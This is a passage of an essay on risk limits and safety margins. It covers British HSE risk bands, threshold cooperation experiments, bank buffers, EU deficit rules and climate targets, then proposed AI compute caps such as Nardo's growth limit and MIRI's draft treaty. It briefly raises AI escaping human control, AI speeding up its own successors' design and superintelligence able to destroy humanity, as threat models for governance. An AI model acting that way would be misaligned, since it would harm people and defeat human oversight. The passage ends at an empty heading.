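| Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | Reduce the risk until further cost would be grossly disproportionate |
| Below about 1 in a million | Keep up good practice |

The upper limit works like a right, because large benefits to other people don't justify exceeding it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical sites, says that operators above the limit must act "almost irrespective of cost". The limit for workers, 1 in 1,000, is looser than the limit for the public, because others impose the risk on the public. The Dutch flood standard also sets an upper limit, which is ten times as strict as the British one for the public.

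At the lower boundary, HSE compares a risk of 1 in a million a year with the risk of dying from any cause, which is about 1 in 100 a year averaged over a lifetime. The added risk increases that total by about 0.01%. Using electricity carries a similar 1-in-a-million risk, and few people would give it up for that reason.

In the middle band, regulators apply the ALARP rule described earlier. Suppose a barrier costs £300,000 and prevents harm worth £200,000. It fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule requires it because £300,000 is not grossly more than £200,000. The law doesn't define "grossly". Evidence at the Sizewell inquiry used a factor of 3 for workers and factors from 2 to 10 for the public, with higher factors for greater risks.

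In the invented case, the scheme's result depends on each person's yearly risk of death, not on the 2% cost. Spread over thirty years, a 3% chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year, and a 1% chance is 1 in 3,000. If the disaster would kill everyone, the risk exceeds the limit of 1 in 10,000 under both targets, and the society has to look for a lower target. If it would kill one person in five, each person's risk is 1 in 5,000 under the present target and 1 in 15,000 under the lower one, so only the lower target is tolerable.

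If the disaster would kill one person in a hundred, both targets fall in the middle band and the cost matters again. At a discount rate of 1%, a factor of 3 reduces the loss needed to justify the lower target from 35% of income to 12%. At 4%, a loss of 75% is now enough, whereas no loss was large enough before. The scheme therefore reduces the influence of the discount rate but does not remove it.

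In practice the upper limit decides few cases. HSE writes that its limits "rarely bite", because most British industries keep risks well below them and the public usually objects to a danger long before it reaches the limit. Most decisions concern risks in the middle band, where HSE expects operators to begin with recognised good practice whatever the estimated risk. Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, still puts the scheme at the centre of its decisions. Some safety consultants think companies rely on the numbers too mechanically, as Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. HSE describes its figures as guidelines to use with common sense.

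Limits on the risk to each person don't cover accidents that kill many people at once, so HSE has a separate rule for those. The chance of an accident at a major industrial site killing 50 or more people should be no higher than 1 in 5,000 a year. By that standard, even the lower target in the invented case would be intolerable. The figure comes from Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged that improvements made the risk from a group of oil, gas and chemical plants just tolerable. The limit was therefore based on what politicians had accepted in one place, much as 2 °C began as a figure governments could agree on. HSE cautions that it may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam.

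The scheme also depends on risk estimates that people can trust. Engineers at a chemical plant can study decades of leaks and fires, and where the estimates are poor they can copy what careful operators do. With a new kind of hazard, there may be no such record and no established practice to copy. HSE then keeps looking for further controls, and rules the activity out if none would reliably bring the risk down to a tolerable level. Britain has rarely ruled out an activity this way, but it did so with 2-naphthylamine, a cancer-causing chemical that vaporises so easily that regulators saw no dependable way to keep workers from breathing it in.

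## Does a lower target change what people do?

People may not aim for the target they are given, although every method of choosing one described so far assumes they will. A country, a bank or a fishing crew usually gains by going slightly over, and this looks harmless if everyone knows the target is cautious. Evidence from laboratory games, bank regulation and European budget rules suggests that a lower target changes behaviour when missing it brings a prompt and fairly certain penalty. When the only deterrent is a disaster somewhere beyond the target, the effect of a lower target depends largely on how precisely people know where the disaster begins.

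### Paying to stay clear of a known line

In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues had groups of six students play a game for real money. Each player started with €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. Players kept whatever they hadn't paid in if the account held at least €120 at the end. Otherwise, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing all of that money, depending on the group.

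A fair share of the €120 is €20, so members of a successful group could each go home with €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €4 of their €40 when the chance of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. Paying is clearly better only at 90%. Even then, only five of the ten groups reached €120. The other five fell a little short, so their members had paid nearly the full amount needed and still faced a 90% chance of losing the rest. At 50% one group in ten succeeded, and at 10% none did.

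A safety margin is meant to prevent near misses like these. A group that aimed for €130 could have fallen a few euros short because of a selfish or careless player and still have been safe. But under the rules, nobody had a reason to pay the extra €10, because anything above €120 gave no further protection.

### When nobody knows where the line is

In an experiment published in 2012, the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation in a game where players suffer a loss if their group misses a threshold. Groups that knew the threshold but not the size of the loss cooperated about as well as groups that knew both. When players didn't know the threshold, cooperation collapsed.

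Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested how much uncertainty people can face and still cooperate. They recruited 500 students and put them in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents, whoever had bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15. The best estimate of the threshold was always 150 chips, but the range around it varied. Before buying, players made non-binding pledges about how many chips they would buy.

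| Where the threshold could lie | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

When the range was 145 to 155, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding it. When the range was 140 to 160, every group suffered the loss. Such a small change matters because of what a single chip is worth to the person who buys it.

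Suppose the threshold lies between 145 and 155, and the group has agreed to buy 155 chips to be safe. A player who holds back one €1 chip saves 95 cents, since the chip would have earned that player 5 cents. The chance of disaster rises by one in ten, and a tenth of €15 is €1.50, so holding back is a bad bargain. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the same missing chip adds only one in twenty to the chance of disaster, which costs the player 75 cents on average. Holding back now pays. The gain and the loss are equal when

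*width of the range* = *loss* / (*price of a chip* − *buyer's own gain from it*) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

The last chip still benefits the group as a whole, since it costs €1 and saves ten people 75 cents each. But its buyer pays the full €1 and saves only 75 cents. When the range is narrow, fear of the disaster is enough to hold an agreement together, as Barrett had argued in theory in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. But when the range is wide, each player does best by leaving the precaution to the others.

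### Does the collapse hold up?

Barrett and Dannenberg's players decided only once, whereas governments can watch each other for years. Hurlstone, White and Newell therefore returned to a ten-round game in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025). Their 240 participants, from an Australian university, played in groups of six. Each player had $40 to keep or contribute, and lost 90% of what they kept if the group's contributions fell short of a threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and halfway through the game some of these received a surprise warning that narrowed the range.

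| What the group knew about the threshold | Average amount paid in | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | $124 | 61% |

Only the narrower warning clearly increased payments. The rise from 42% to 61% could be luck, because there were only ten groups of each kind. A 2015 study led by Dannenberg, *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*, had used the same game without the warnings and found similar success rates of 100% for a known threshold and about 42% for an unknown one. In an earlier version of that study, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, groups did worst when they didn't know the odds of each possible threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* notes,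 however, that other experiments found no such effect.

Uncertainty seems to do less harm here than in the game with chips, where the chance of escape fell to roughly zero. Part of the difference comes from the range of possible thresholds. Here the threshold may be anywhere from $0 upwards, so a group that contributes $101 has a 42% chance of having contributed enough, whereas in the chip game it lies between 100 and 200 chips, so a group that buys 99 cannot have bought enough.

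The groups that received the narrow warning were also reluctant to pay for a margin. If each player paid $20, the group would reach the best estimate of $120, and each player would have an even chance of losing most of their remaining $20. They would keep $11 on average. If each paid $22, the group would reach $132 and everyone would keep $18 for certain. Only two groups in ten paid that much. A player who pays the extra $2 alone gains about 25 cents on average, whereas each player gains $7 if all six pay it.

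Uncertainty also does harm for reasons other than free-riding. *On the Provision of Public Goods* cites experiments in which people who were less sure of the size of a shared resource tended to overestimate it, and so took too much. One explanation for the overestimates is optimism.

People who live off a shared resource may do better than students. In *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020) had 256 fishers on Colombia's Caribbean coast play a game in groups of four, with a stock of 50 fish and a small payment for each one caught. In some groups, a climate event might strike in any round, after which the stock would hardly reproduce if it fell below 28. Fishers in these groups caught less than those who faced no such danger, and were no less willing to keep to a fair share of the catch. Rocha and colleagues conclude that communicating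 uncertainty matters more for policy than pinning down where tipping points lie.

That conclusion goes too far, because the fishers could talk to each other and had the same number to stay above. They didn't know whether the danger was real, but they knew any danger would begin at 28 fish. The result fits Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier finding that people cope well with doubt about how bad a disaster will be, but not with doubt about where it begins.

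### Why a cautious target invites small breaches

Suppose everyone in the game with chips knows the threshold is exactly 150, and the group agrees to buy 160 in case someone falls short. If the others keep their word, a player who holds back one chip saves 95 cents and harms nobody. All ten players can reason this way, so the total will drift down towards 150. The group loses its margin but should still meet the threshold, because one chip fewer would cost every player €15.

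Suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160. The group then has a much better reason to buy 160 chips, but its members have no natural point at which to stop holding back. A member who withholds the next chip saves 95 cents and loses 75 cents on average, whether the total is 160 or 150. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore makes a margin more valuable but also less stable.

One option is to present the cautious target as the danger line itself. Many people have understood 2 °C this way, and the belief may have helped governments agree on it. But the belief lasts only until people check the evidence or see the line crossed without an obvious disaster.

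Governments can instead attach a penalty to the target. In the game with a range of 140 to 160, a player gains 20 cents on average by holding back a chip, so a fine of 25 cents per missing chip would make buying a full share each player's best choice. With a range of 100 to 200, the average loss from holding back a chip is only 15 cents, and the fine has to exceed 80 cents. A penalty can therefore be far smaller than the catastrophe it helps to prevent, but it has to be larger when people are less sure where the threshold is. A fine also gives players a sharp threshold at the agreed number, even if the threshold for catastrophe is uncertain.

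Barrett and Dannenberg reach a similar conclusion about treaties, though they didn't test fines in this experiment. Their example is the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade in the harmful chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Those restrictions made joining worthwhile for each country, whatever it thought about the ozone layer. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change also had a penalty, under which countries that missed their targets had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it would leave the treaty. A penalty restores the sharp line only if countries can't avoid it so easily.

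### The buffer that banks would not use

Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, known as capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors. Since the financial crisis of 2008, they have also required buffers on top of the minimum. Banks are supposed to build these up in good years and draw on them in bad ones, so they can absorb losses and keep lending. When the pandemic began in 2020, supervisors told banks to use their buffers.

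For example, a bank might have €100 million of loans and €11 million of capital, and be required to hold capital worth at least 8% of its loans, plus a buffer of another 2.5%. If €1 million of the loans go bad, it has €10 million of capital for €99 million of loans, or 10.1%, which is far above the minimum but inside the buffer. The bank can stay there, as the regulators intend, or cut its loans to about €95 million to get back to 10.5%.

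Banks in the euro area tended to cut lending. *Caution* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2022) compared loans to the same firms from different banks, to separate the banks' willingness to lend from the firms' need to borrow. Banks close to their buffers lent about 3.5% less than other banks. Firms that relied on these banks couldn't fully replace the missing loans. They borrowed about 2.5% less than other firms and cut their workforce by close to 1%.

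Regulators allowed banks to use their buffers, but the consequences discouraged them from doing so. A bank that dips into its buffer has to limit dividends and bonuses, and investors may take the dip as a sign of trouble. It also has to send its supervisor a plan for refilling the buffer without knowing how long it will have. Many banks therefore treat the top of the buffer as the limit in practice, and hold a further reserve above it to avoid ever using the buffer.

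Lowering the requirements themselves did increase lending. *Bank capital buffers and lending in the euro area during the pandemic* (Couaillier, Lo Duca and colleagues, 2021) reports that authorities freed more than €140 billion of capital in this way, and that lending by the banks that benefited rose by about 3.1%. Banks close to their buffers responded most. Banks that would not go below the requirements when supervisors allowed it were willing to lend more once supervisors lowered them.

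The size of the damage is uncertain. The 2021 analysis put the shortfall in lending at 2.7 percentage points and the fall in borrowing by the affected firms at 5.3%, about twice the later estimate. Euro area banks as a whole still met the demand for credit, with the help of government guarantees. IFR's *Capital buffers face tweak amid stigma stress* reports that a Federal Reserve working paper found that US banks near their minimum also cut credit to small private firms. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets the international rules, saw only "some indications" of a link between spare capital and lending, and MLex's *Bank buffer usability* (2022) reports that the committee thought a change of policy premature. According to the Basel Committee's *Newsletter on positive cycle-neutral countercyclical capital buffer rates*, some countries have since made more of the buffer releasable. Banks build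 up this part in normal times, and regulators can lift the requirement in a crisis.

An unused buffer still protects depositors by making the bank safer. But a buffer is also meant to let the bank take a loss without passing it on to borrowers, and it can't do that if it goes unused. Anyone who sets a margin has to decide whether people may use it and, if so, what will happen to those who do.

### The limit that governments aimed for

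The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set a ceiling of 3% of national output on a government's yearly deficit, a round number that French budget officials had come up with about a decade earlier. In 1997 European governments agreed to aim for budgets close to balance or in surplus. This left a margin of about three percentage points, so that a recession would not push them through the ceiling.

Many governments aimed for the 3% deficit limit rather than staying well below it. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, economists at the International Monetary Fund, found in *Bunching at 3 Percent* (2018) that the limit restrained the heaviest borrowers, making very large deficits rarer. But surpluses also became rarer, and more budgets ended up with deficits near 3%. Governments that might have borrowed less seem to have treated the limit as permission to borrow up to it.

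Running a deficit close to the 3% limit becomes a problem in a recession. In a typical EU country, each percentage point by which output falls below its normal level adds about half a point to the deficit, because tax revenue drops and more people claim benefits. If output falls 4% below normal, a government that started with a balanced budget reaches a deficit of 2%, while one that started at 3% reaches 5% and has to cut spending or break the rule while the economy is weak.

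The penalties might have prevented this if governments had not been judging each other. No EU government has ever paid a fine for running too large a deficit. In November 2003, EU finance ministers put the procedure against France and Germany on hold, and in 2016 they set the fines for Spain and Portugal at zero.

The EU rewrote the rules in 2024 to include an explicit margin. A government whose debt or deficit is above the treaty's limits now has to keep improving its budget until its "structural" deficit, which leaves out the effects of booms and recessions, is at most 1.5% of output. The regulation calls the gap between this figure and the treaty's 3% deficit limit a "resilience margin". By the rule of thumb above, this margin can absorb a fall in output to 3% below normal.

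The old rules allowed most euro countries a structural deficit of only 0.5% of output, which left a margin of 2.5 points below the 3% limit, but many governments never met that target. The reformers accepted a smaller margin in the hope that governments would keep to it. Each government now agrees a spending path for several years, which the European Commission can check. It is too early to tell if this works. In 2025 more than a dozen governments got permission to exceed their agreed spending by up to 1.5% of output a year for defence, which is as much as the entire new margin.

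Banks and governments behaved so differently largely because only banks faced consequences before reaching the limit. A bank faces restrictions on payouts to shareholders as soon as it enters its buffer, and these tighten as it goes deeper. Under the old rules, a government faced no consequence for moving from a deficit of 1% to 3%, and might not have faced one for moving from 3% to 4%. Missing a target set below the limit needs to have some consequence of its own, or people will treat the whole margin as room to use.

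### After a target is missed

When a target becomes unreachable, governments can keep it, replace it, or quietly change what it means. In *Modifying the 2°C Target*, Geden (2013) called 2 °C already "patently unrealistic" and argued that an unreachable target neither inspires people nor guides policy. He expected the EU to reinterpret the target rather than openly revise it, because reinterpretation was politically less risky. Climate modellers could change their assumptions to let emissions peak a few years later, or politicians could treat 2 °C as a level the world might temporarily exceed. AI companies have also revised commitments that had become inconvenient.

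Jordan, Rayner and colleagues (2013), in *Going beyond two degrees?*, describe the dilemma of a target that looks out of reach. Giving it up may ensure that it is missed, but keeping it may make the whole policy less credible. When the American climate envoy Todd Stern reportedly called in 2012 for the 2 °C target to be dropped from the talks, a minister from the Marshall Islands replied that this meant giving up the fight before it had begun. One option the paper discusses is to aim to stay below 2 °C while building for 3 or 4 °C and making contingency plans for 5 to 7 °C. Jordan and colleagues thought the risks of the alternatives might lead governments to recommit to 2 °C as the least unattractive choice.

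In 2015 governments kept their goal of limiting warming to 2 °C and added a lower one of 1.5 °C, which seems to have changed their plans. In 2018 the IPCC calculated that CO2 emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 for 1.5 °C, about twenty years earlier than for 2 °C. The EU had based its earlier aim of cutting emissions by 80 to 95% by 2050 on the 2 °C target. In 2021 it wrote net zero by 2050 into law. But global CO2 emissions were still rising in 2024.

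Geden was right about targets being reinterpreted. Many scenarios that the IPCC counts as meeting the 1.5 °C goal exceed it by up to 0.1 °C for some decades before coming back down, and another group exceeds it by up to 0.3 °C. Someone who hears that 1.5 °C is "still possible" may not realise that this now often means crossing it temporarily.

The 2018 report also led to the slogan that the world had twelve years left to save the climate. Shinichiro Asayama, Geden and colleagues warned in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that such a deadline could backfire. If it passes without a visible catastrophe, some people will decide that the alarm was false and others that it is too late to act. A sense of emergency could also seem to justify drastic measures, such as dimming sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere.

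Robert Kopp and colleagues argue in *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (2025) that climate tipping points are too uncertain and too abstract to prompt action or to serve as policy goals, and that the phrase leads people to confuse political benchmarks such as 1.5 °C with properties of the climate itself. The games support the first claim, since players cooperate less when nobody knows where the threshold is. But Hurlstone and colleagues cite another experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg in which groups facing an uncertain threshold still cooperated more than groups facing none. Talking about thresholds may therefore help, provided that nobody claims to know exactly where they are.

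A missed target can still be useful as a level to return to. The damage depends on how far warming goes above 1.5 °C and how soon it falls back, and abandoning the number would remove the agreed standard for judging both. In July 2025, when the world was very close to passing 1.5 °C, the International Court of Justice still treated it as the primary temperature goal of the Paris Agreement.

Governments can also use a target as an excuse to exceed it, on the grounds that they will return to it later. A bank that enters its buffer has to submit a plan for refilling it, and a government above the deficit limit normally has to improve its budget by at least 0.5% of output each year. The Paris Agreement has no similar requirements for overshooting its temperature goal. It sets no maximum peak and no date for returning, and it doesn't settle who has to remove the CO2. The IPCC estimates that lowering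 the temperature by 0.1 °C requires removing about 220 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air. Returning from 1.7 to 1.5 °C would therefore require removing about eleven years' worth of today's emissions after emissions had stopped. People currently remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, nearly all of it by growing forests.

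## What would a target with a margin look like for AI development?

If warming passes 1.5 °C, governments can measure the overshoot and may be able to bring the temperature back down later. With AI, nobody has agreed on what to measure, and some of the feared outcomes, such as a system escaping human control, might be irreversible. Anyone setting a target with a margin therefore has to choose a proxy first. The proposals so far would limit the computing that goes into a model, what the model can do, the risk it poses, or how fast the technology advances.

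### Choosing what to measure

Developers build a modern AI model by using specialised chips to run vast numbers of calculations, which gradually adjust the model until it performs well. *Training compute* is the total number of these calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate it before training starts, and an inspector with access to the chips can check it. But *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls it a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. More compute usually makes a model more capable, but better data or training methods can do the same, and a capable model isn't always dangerous.

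Tests of *capability* measure the danger more directly. Evaluators can check, for example, whether a model gives useful instructions for making a biological weapon. But they can only test a model that has already been trained, and they may miss some of what it can do. The danger also depends on who can use the model and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies may set their capability thresholds too strictly if they ignore the likelihood of harm.

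Estimated *risk* combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. There is no record of AI catastrophes comparable to aviation engineers' long records of how parts fail. Companies also have an incentive to make their own risk estimates low. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, work out which capabilities would exceed it without extra safeguards, and base their decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. They would use compute only to pick out models for closer examination, as the EU's AI Act does with its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

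The speed of AI progress is as easy to measure as the quantity that is growing. It determines how long people have to notice the danger and react, but it doesn't show how far away the danger is.

| Quantity | When people can know it | How well it tracks danger |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Loosely, and less well as methods improve |
| Measured capability | After training, if the tests are good | Better, but it leaves out who uses the model and for what |
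| Estimated risk | Only roughly, even after training | Directly, if the estimate is right |
| Speed of progress | From one model to the next | Not by itself |

The measures most closely tied to the danger become available last, so a margin has to allow for the delay. If each new model takes five times as much compute as the one before and nobody can test it until it is finished, a capability limit has to be set far enough below the dangerous level that one more model would not reach it. Margins can also stack up unnoticed, as they do in toxicology, when someone derives a capability limit from a risk limit, then a compute limit from the capability limit, and adds a little caution at each stage.

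### A speed limit modelled on 2 °C

In 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Cleo Nardo proposed a limit on the growth of training compute in a forum post, *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten. The compute used in the largest training runs had been growing by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 3.2. Nardo wanted humanity to keep this growth below 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of 1.58, from 2020 until 2050. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI had recently suggested the 0.2 figure.

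Nardo took the idea from climate policy. In Nardo's view, the 2 °C target gave governments, companies and campaigners a clear number to work towards even though they disagreed about reasons and methods. The AI target therefore comes with no particular justification and no policy for achieving it. It is meant to be a focal point, like the 50 km/h speed limit in cities. It also includes no estimate of where danger begins, so it contains no safety margin.

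The cap starts from the largest models of 2022, at about 10²⁴ FLOP:

*cap* = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (*year* − 2022))

The cap doubles every 18 months and grows a hundredfold each decade, reaching about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2025, 10²⁸ in 2042 and 4 × 10²⁹ in 2050. Ten years of growth at the old pace would take 25 years under the cap. Nardo thought people would lose little by waiting, because the economy needs five to ten years to adapt to a shock on the scale of ChatGPT.

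Nardo left the exact measure open but suggested an "effective training footprint", with rules that close some loopholes. If a company retrains an existing model, the compute used to train the original counts too. If it combines several models into one, it has to add up their footprints. If somebody discovers a major new method that needs only a tenth of the compute for the same performance, a model trained that way counts for ten times its actual compute.

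Developers soon far exceeded the cap. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. That is about 126 times the cap for 2025, and the formula would not allow a model of that size until 2035. Other companies had passed the cap too. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites estimates that about 30 publicly available models had exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by April 2025, and that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. No government had adopted Nardo's target, so this doesn't show whether a target backed by penalties would have worked.

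### What a speed limit can and cannot do

A limit on the level forbids models above a certain size for as long as it stays in force, whereas a limit on the rate eventually allows any size. Suppose danger begins at 10²⁸ FLOP. Nardo's cap would reach that threshold in 2042, while fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach it around the middle of 2027. The cap would delay reaching the threshold by about fifteen years and then permit developers to exceed it.

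The protection depends on how people use those years. If researchers need ten years to learn how to make such a model safe, the cap leaves five to spare, a margin measured in time. If they need twenty, or nobody does the work, the cap only postpones the disaster. One reader of the post preferred a halt until people understood the systems better, and remarked that climate targets don't contain a fixed temperature rise per decade. The German council's climate window did limit the speed of warming, but the limit tightened as temperature neared the maximum allowed. Nardo's rule sets no maximum until 2050 and doesn't tighten as compute approaches any danger point.

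How fast compute grows also determines how wide a margin a level limit needs. Suppose governments take two years to notice a danger, agree on a response and stop the training. If compute grows fivefold a year, it rises 25-fold in that time, so they would have to act at 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to stop short of 10²⁸. Grok 4's training has already used more than that. At Nardo's rate, compute rises only 2.5-fold in two years, and governments could wait until 4 × 10²⁷. A speed limit is therefore most useful together with a level limit.

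All this assumes that slower growth in compute would slow AI. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimate the effect in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure ability by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes in half of its attempts. From 2019 to 2025 this doubled about every seven months. In their model, researchers improve training methods by running experiments, which also need compute, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, under which growth slows from about 2028, they project that AI able to complete month-long tasks in half of its attempts would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

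Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this by comparing small and large models from two families, with the same training methods used within each family. Time horizons rose with compute roughly as they expected, but two families are limited evidence. If their model is right and Nardo's rate applied to all of a company's research computing, the time horizon would grow about two-thirds more slowly. But Nardo's cap covers only single training runs, so companies could still run as many small experiments as they liked. The model also assumes that AI systems won't do the research themselves and speed up progress without more chips.

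### Unused chips, better methods and a late start

If a cap stops developers from using all the chips they can buy, unused computing power builds up, and a rule-breaker could use it to leap ahead. This is called a *compute overhang*. One reader argued that the cap should rise slightly faster than Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Another pointed out that the cap already did, since it doubles every 18 months.

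That reply accounts for better chips but not for more chips. Kumar and Manning use one projection in which the world's stock of AI computing power grows 2.25-fold a year. If that happened while the cap held, the number of maximum-size models the world could train at once would rise about 33-fold in a decade. Companies would probably buy fewer chips under a cap, which would shrink the overhang. One reader also thought that stopping rule-breakers might be easier than making advanced AI safe in a hurry. Even so, somebody would have to track the chips as well as the training runs.

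Better training methods are a harder problem, because they lower the number of FLOP at which danger begins. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, discusses this in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, and adds that the recent trend looks faster. Even the threefold rate uses up most of the time that Nardo's cap would buy, if the cap applies to raw compute:

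| Where danger begins | Nardo's cap reaches it | Fivefold growth from Grok 4 reaches it | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 10²⁸ FLOP | 2042 | 2027 | about 15 years |
| At 10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2025, then falling threefold a year | 2030 | 2026 | about 4 years |

Nardo's footprint is meant to correct for such improvements, at least the major ones. If all of the threefold gain counted, the raw compute that developers could use would have to shrink by almost half every year. The cap for 2025 would have been about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁴. Someone would also have to measure the gain each year. Readers suggested adjusting the cap with a basket of standard tests, as economists measure inflation with a basket of goods, but one of them noticed that developers could get around the cap by moving into fields that the basket didn't cover.

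The remaining objection was that the cap came too late. Nardo put GPT-4 at 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 18 times the limit for 2023, and calculated that the rule would have postponed it until March 2029. A reader objected that agreement was unlikely because every company without a GPT-4 of its own would have to accept second-class status until then. Nardo had deliberately started the cap from 1 January 2022, because if it started from the size models had reached on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser cap could get one by delaying the talks.

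Nardo added that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had worked even though some countries kept their weapons. The reader replied that, unlike OpenAI, those countries could threaten the others. Both had a point in 2023, but the case for the early baseline has weakened as the gap has grown from 18-fold to 126-fold. Adopting that baseline now would ban new models the size of Grok 4 until 2035.

### A limit far below today's models

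MIRI proposes a target set as a level instead of a rate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity.

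| Compute for training a new model | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Only with prior approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² FLOP | Free |

People could keep using existing models of any size and train them further with up to 10²³ FLOP. The treaty could make exceptions for things like self-driving cars and medical technology. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be at a monitored site. A 16-chip cluster could reach 10²² FLOP in little more than a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so someone with a small hidden cluster might evade the monitoring but would find it hard to break the ban.

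A training run at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP cost around a million dollars in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a near-frontier model, took about four times as much compute as the limit allows, and Grok 4 took 500 times as much. MIRI set the limit this low even though it believed that the leading models of the time were not dangerous in the relevant sense. Its main reason is that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence. Researchers can predict fairly well how larger models will score at predicting text, but not what those models will be able to do. The draft's opening article forbids anything that "materially" advances towards superintelligence, because the point of no return is unknown.

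MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but it chose to limit compute because capability tests come only after training, when it may be impossible to contain the model. Koessler and colleagues, by contrast, think compute is too loose a proxy to determine what may go ahead. Tests before release are early enough if the main danger is that criminals will misuse a released model. But if a model could do serious harm while still inside the company, for example by speeding up the design of its successors, a limit has to apply before training.

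Another reason for the low limit is that AI methods keep improving. MIRI expected its treaty to take one or two years to come into force. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would by then match a present-day model trained with three to nine times as much. MIRI also thought that existing models might be close to doing AI research on their own. A higher limit would be easier to monitor, since inspectors can spot 100,000 chips more easily than 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight.

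A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP could still be useful even though companies have trained models far above it without a catastrophe, because better methods lower the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous. The earlier planner who took over at 90 had nothing to gain by going back to levels already shown to be safe, since the danger line in that case was fixed. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained with the compute allowed by the new limit would match Grok 4 in less than six years.

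For this reason, the draft also restricts research on better methods and would limit monitored training to techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues think this is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They concede that a single discovery can be worth years of ordinary progress. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. The research ban and the low compute limit can partly substitute for each other, since the better the ban works, the less the limit has to allow for future discoveries.

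MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog with a cliff somewhere ahead, where the right response is to brake hard. The comparison assumes that the cliff exists and that stopping has little downside. Suppose the line is equally likely to lie in any of the ten orders of magnitude of compute above Grok 4. Each tenfold increase in compute then adds ten percentage points to the chance of crossing it. Whether that is a reason to stop depends on how bad crossing it would be, and Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Their case for a very low limit therefore depends at least as much on the size of the loss as on the uncertainty.

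MIRI calls its figures best guesses and built a way to revise them into the treaty. The head of the treaty's technical body could change the compute limits at once if waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either country could end an emergency tightening by withholding approval.

Other draft treaties use compute differently. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) combines a "Moratorium Threshold", which no developer may exceed, with a "Danger Threshold", above which regulation applies. Under *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a developer who crosses the compute threshold faces audits of the model, its security and the company's management. This follows Koessler and colleagues' recommendation to use compute as a trigger for closer inspection. A threshold that only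 triggers audits can be set well below the point of danger with little burden on developers of harmless models, who can still go ahead after passing the audits.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

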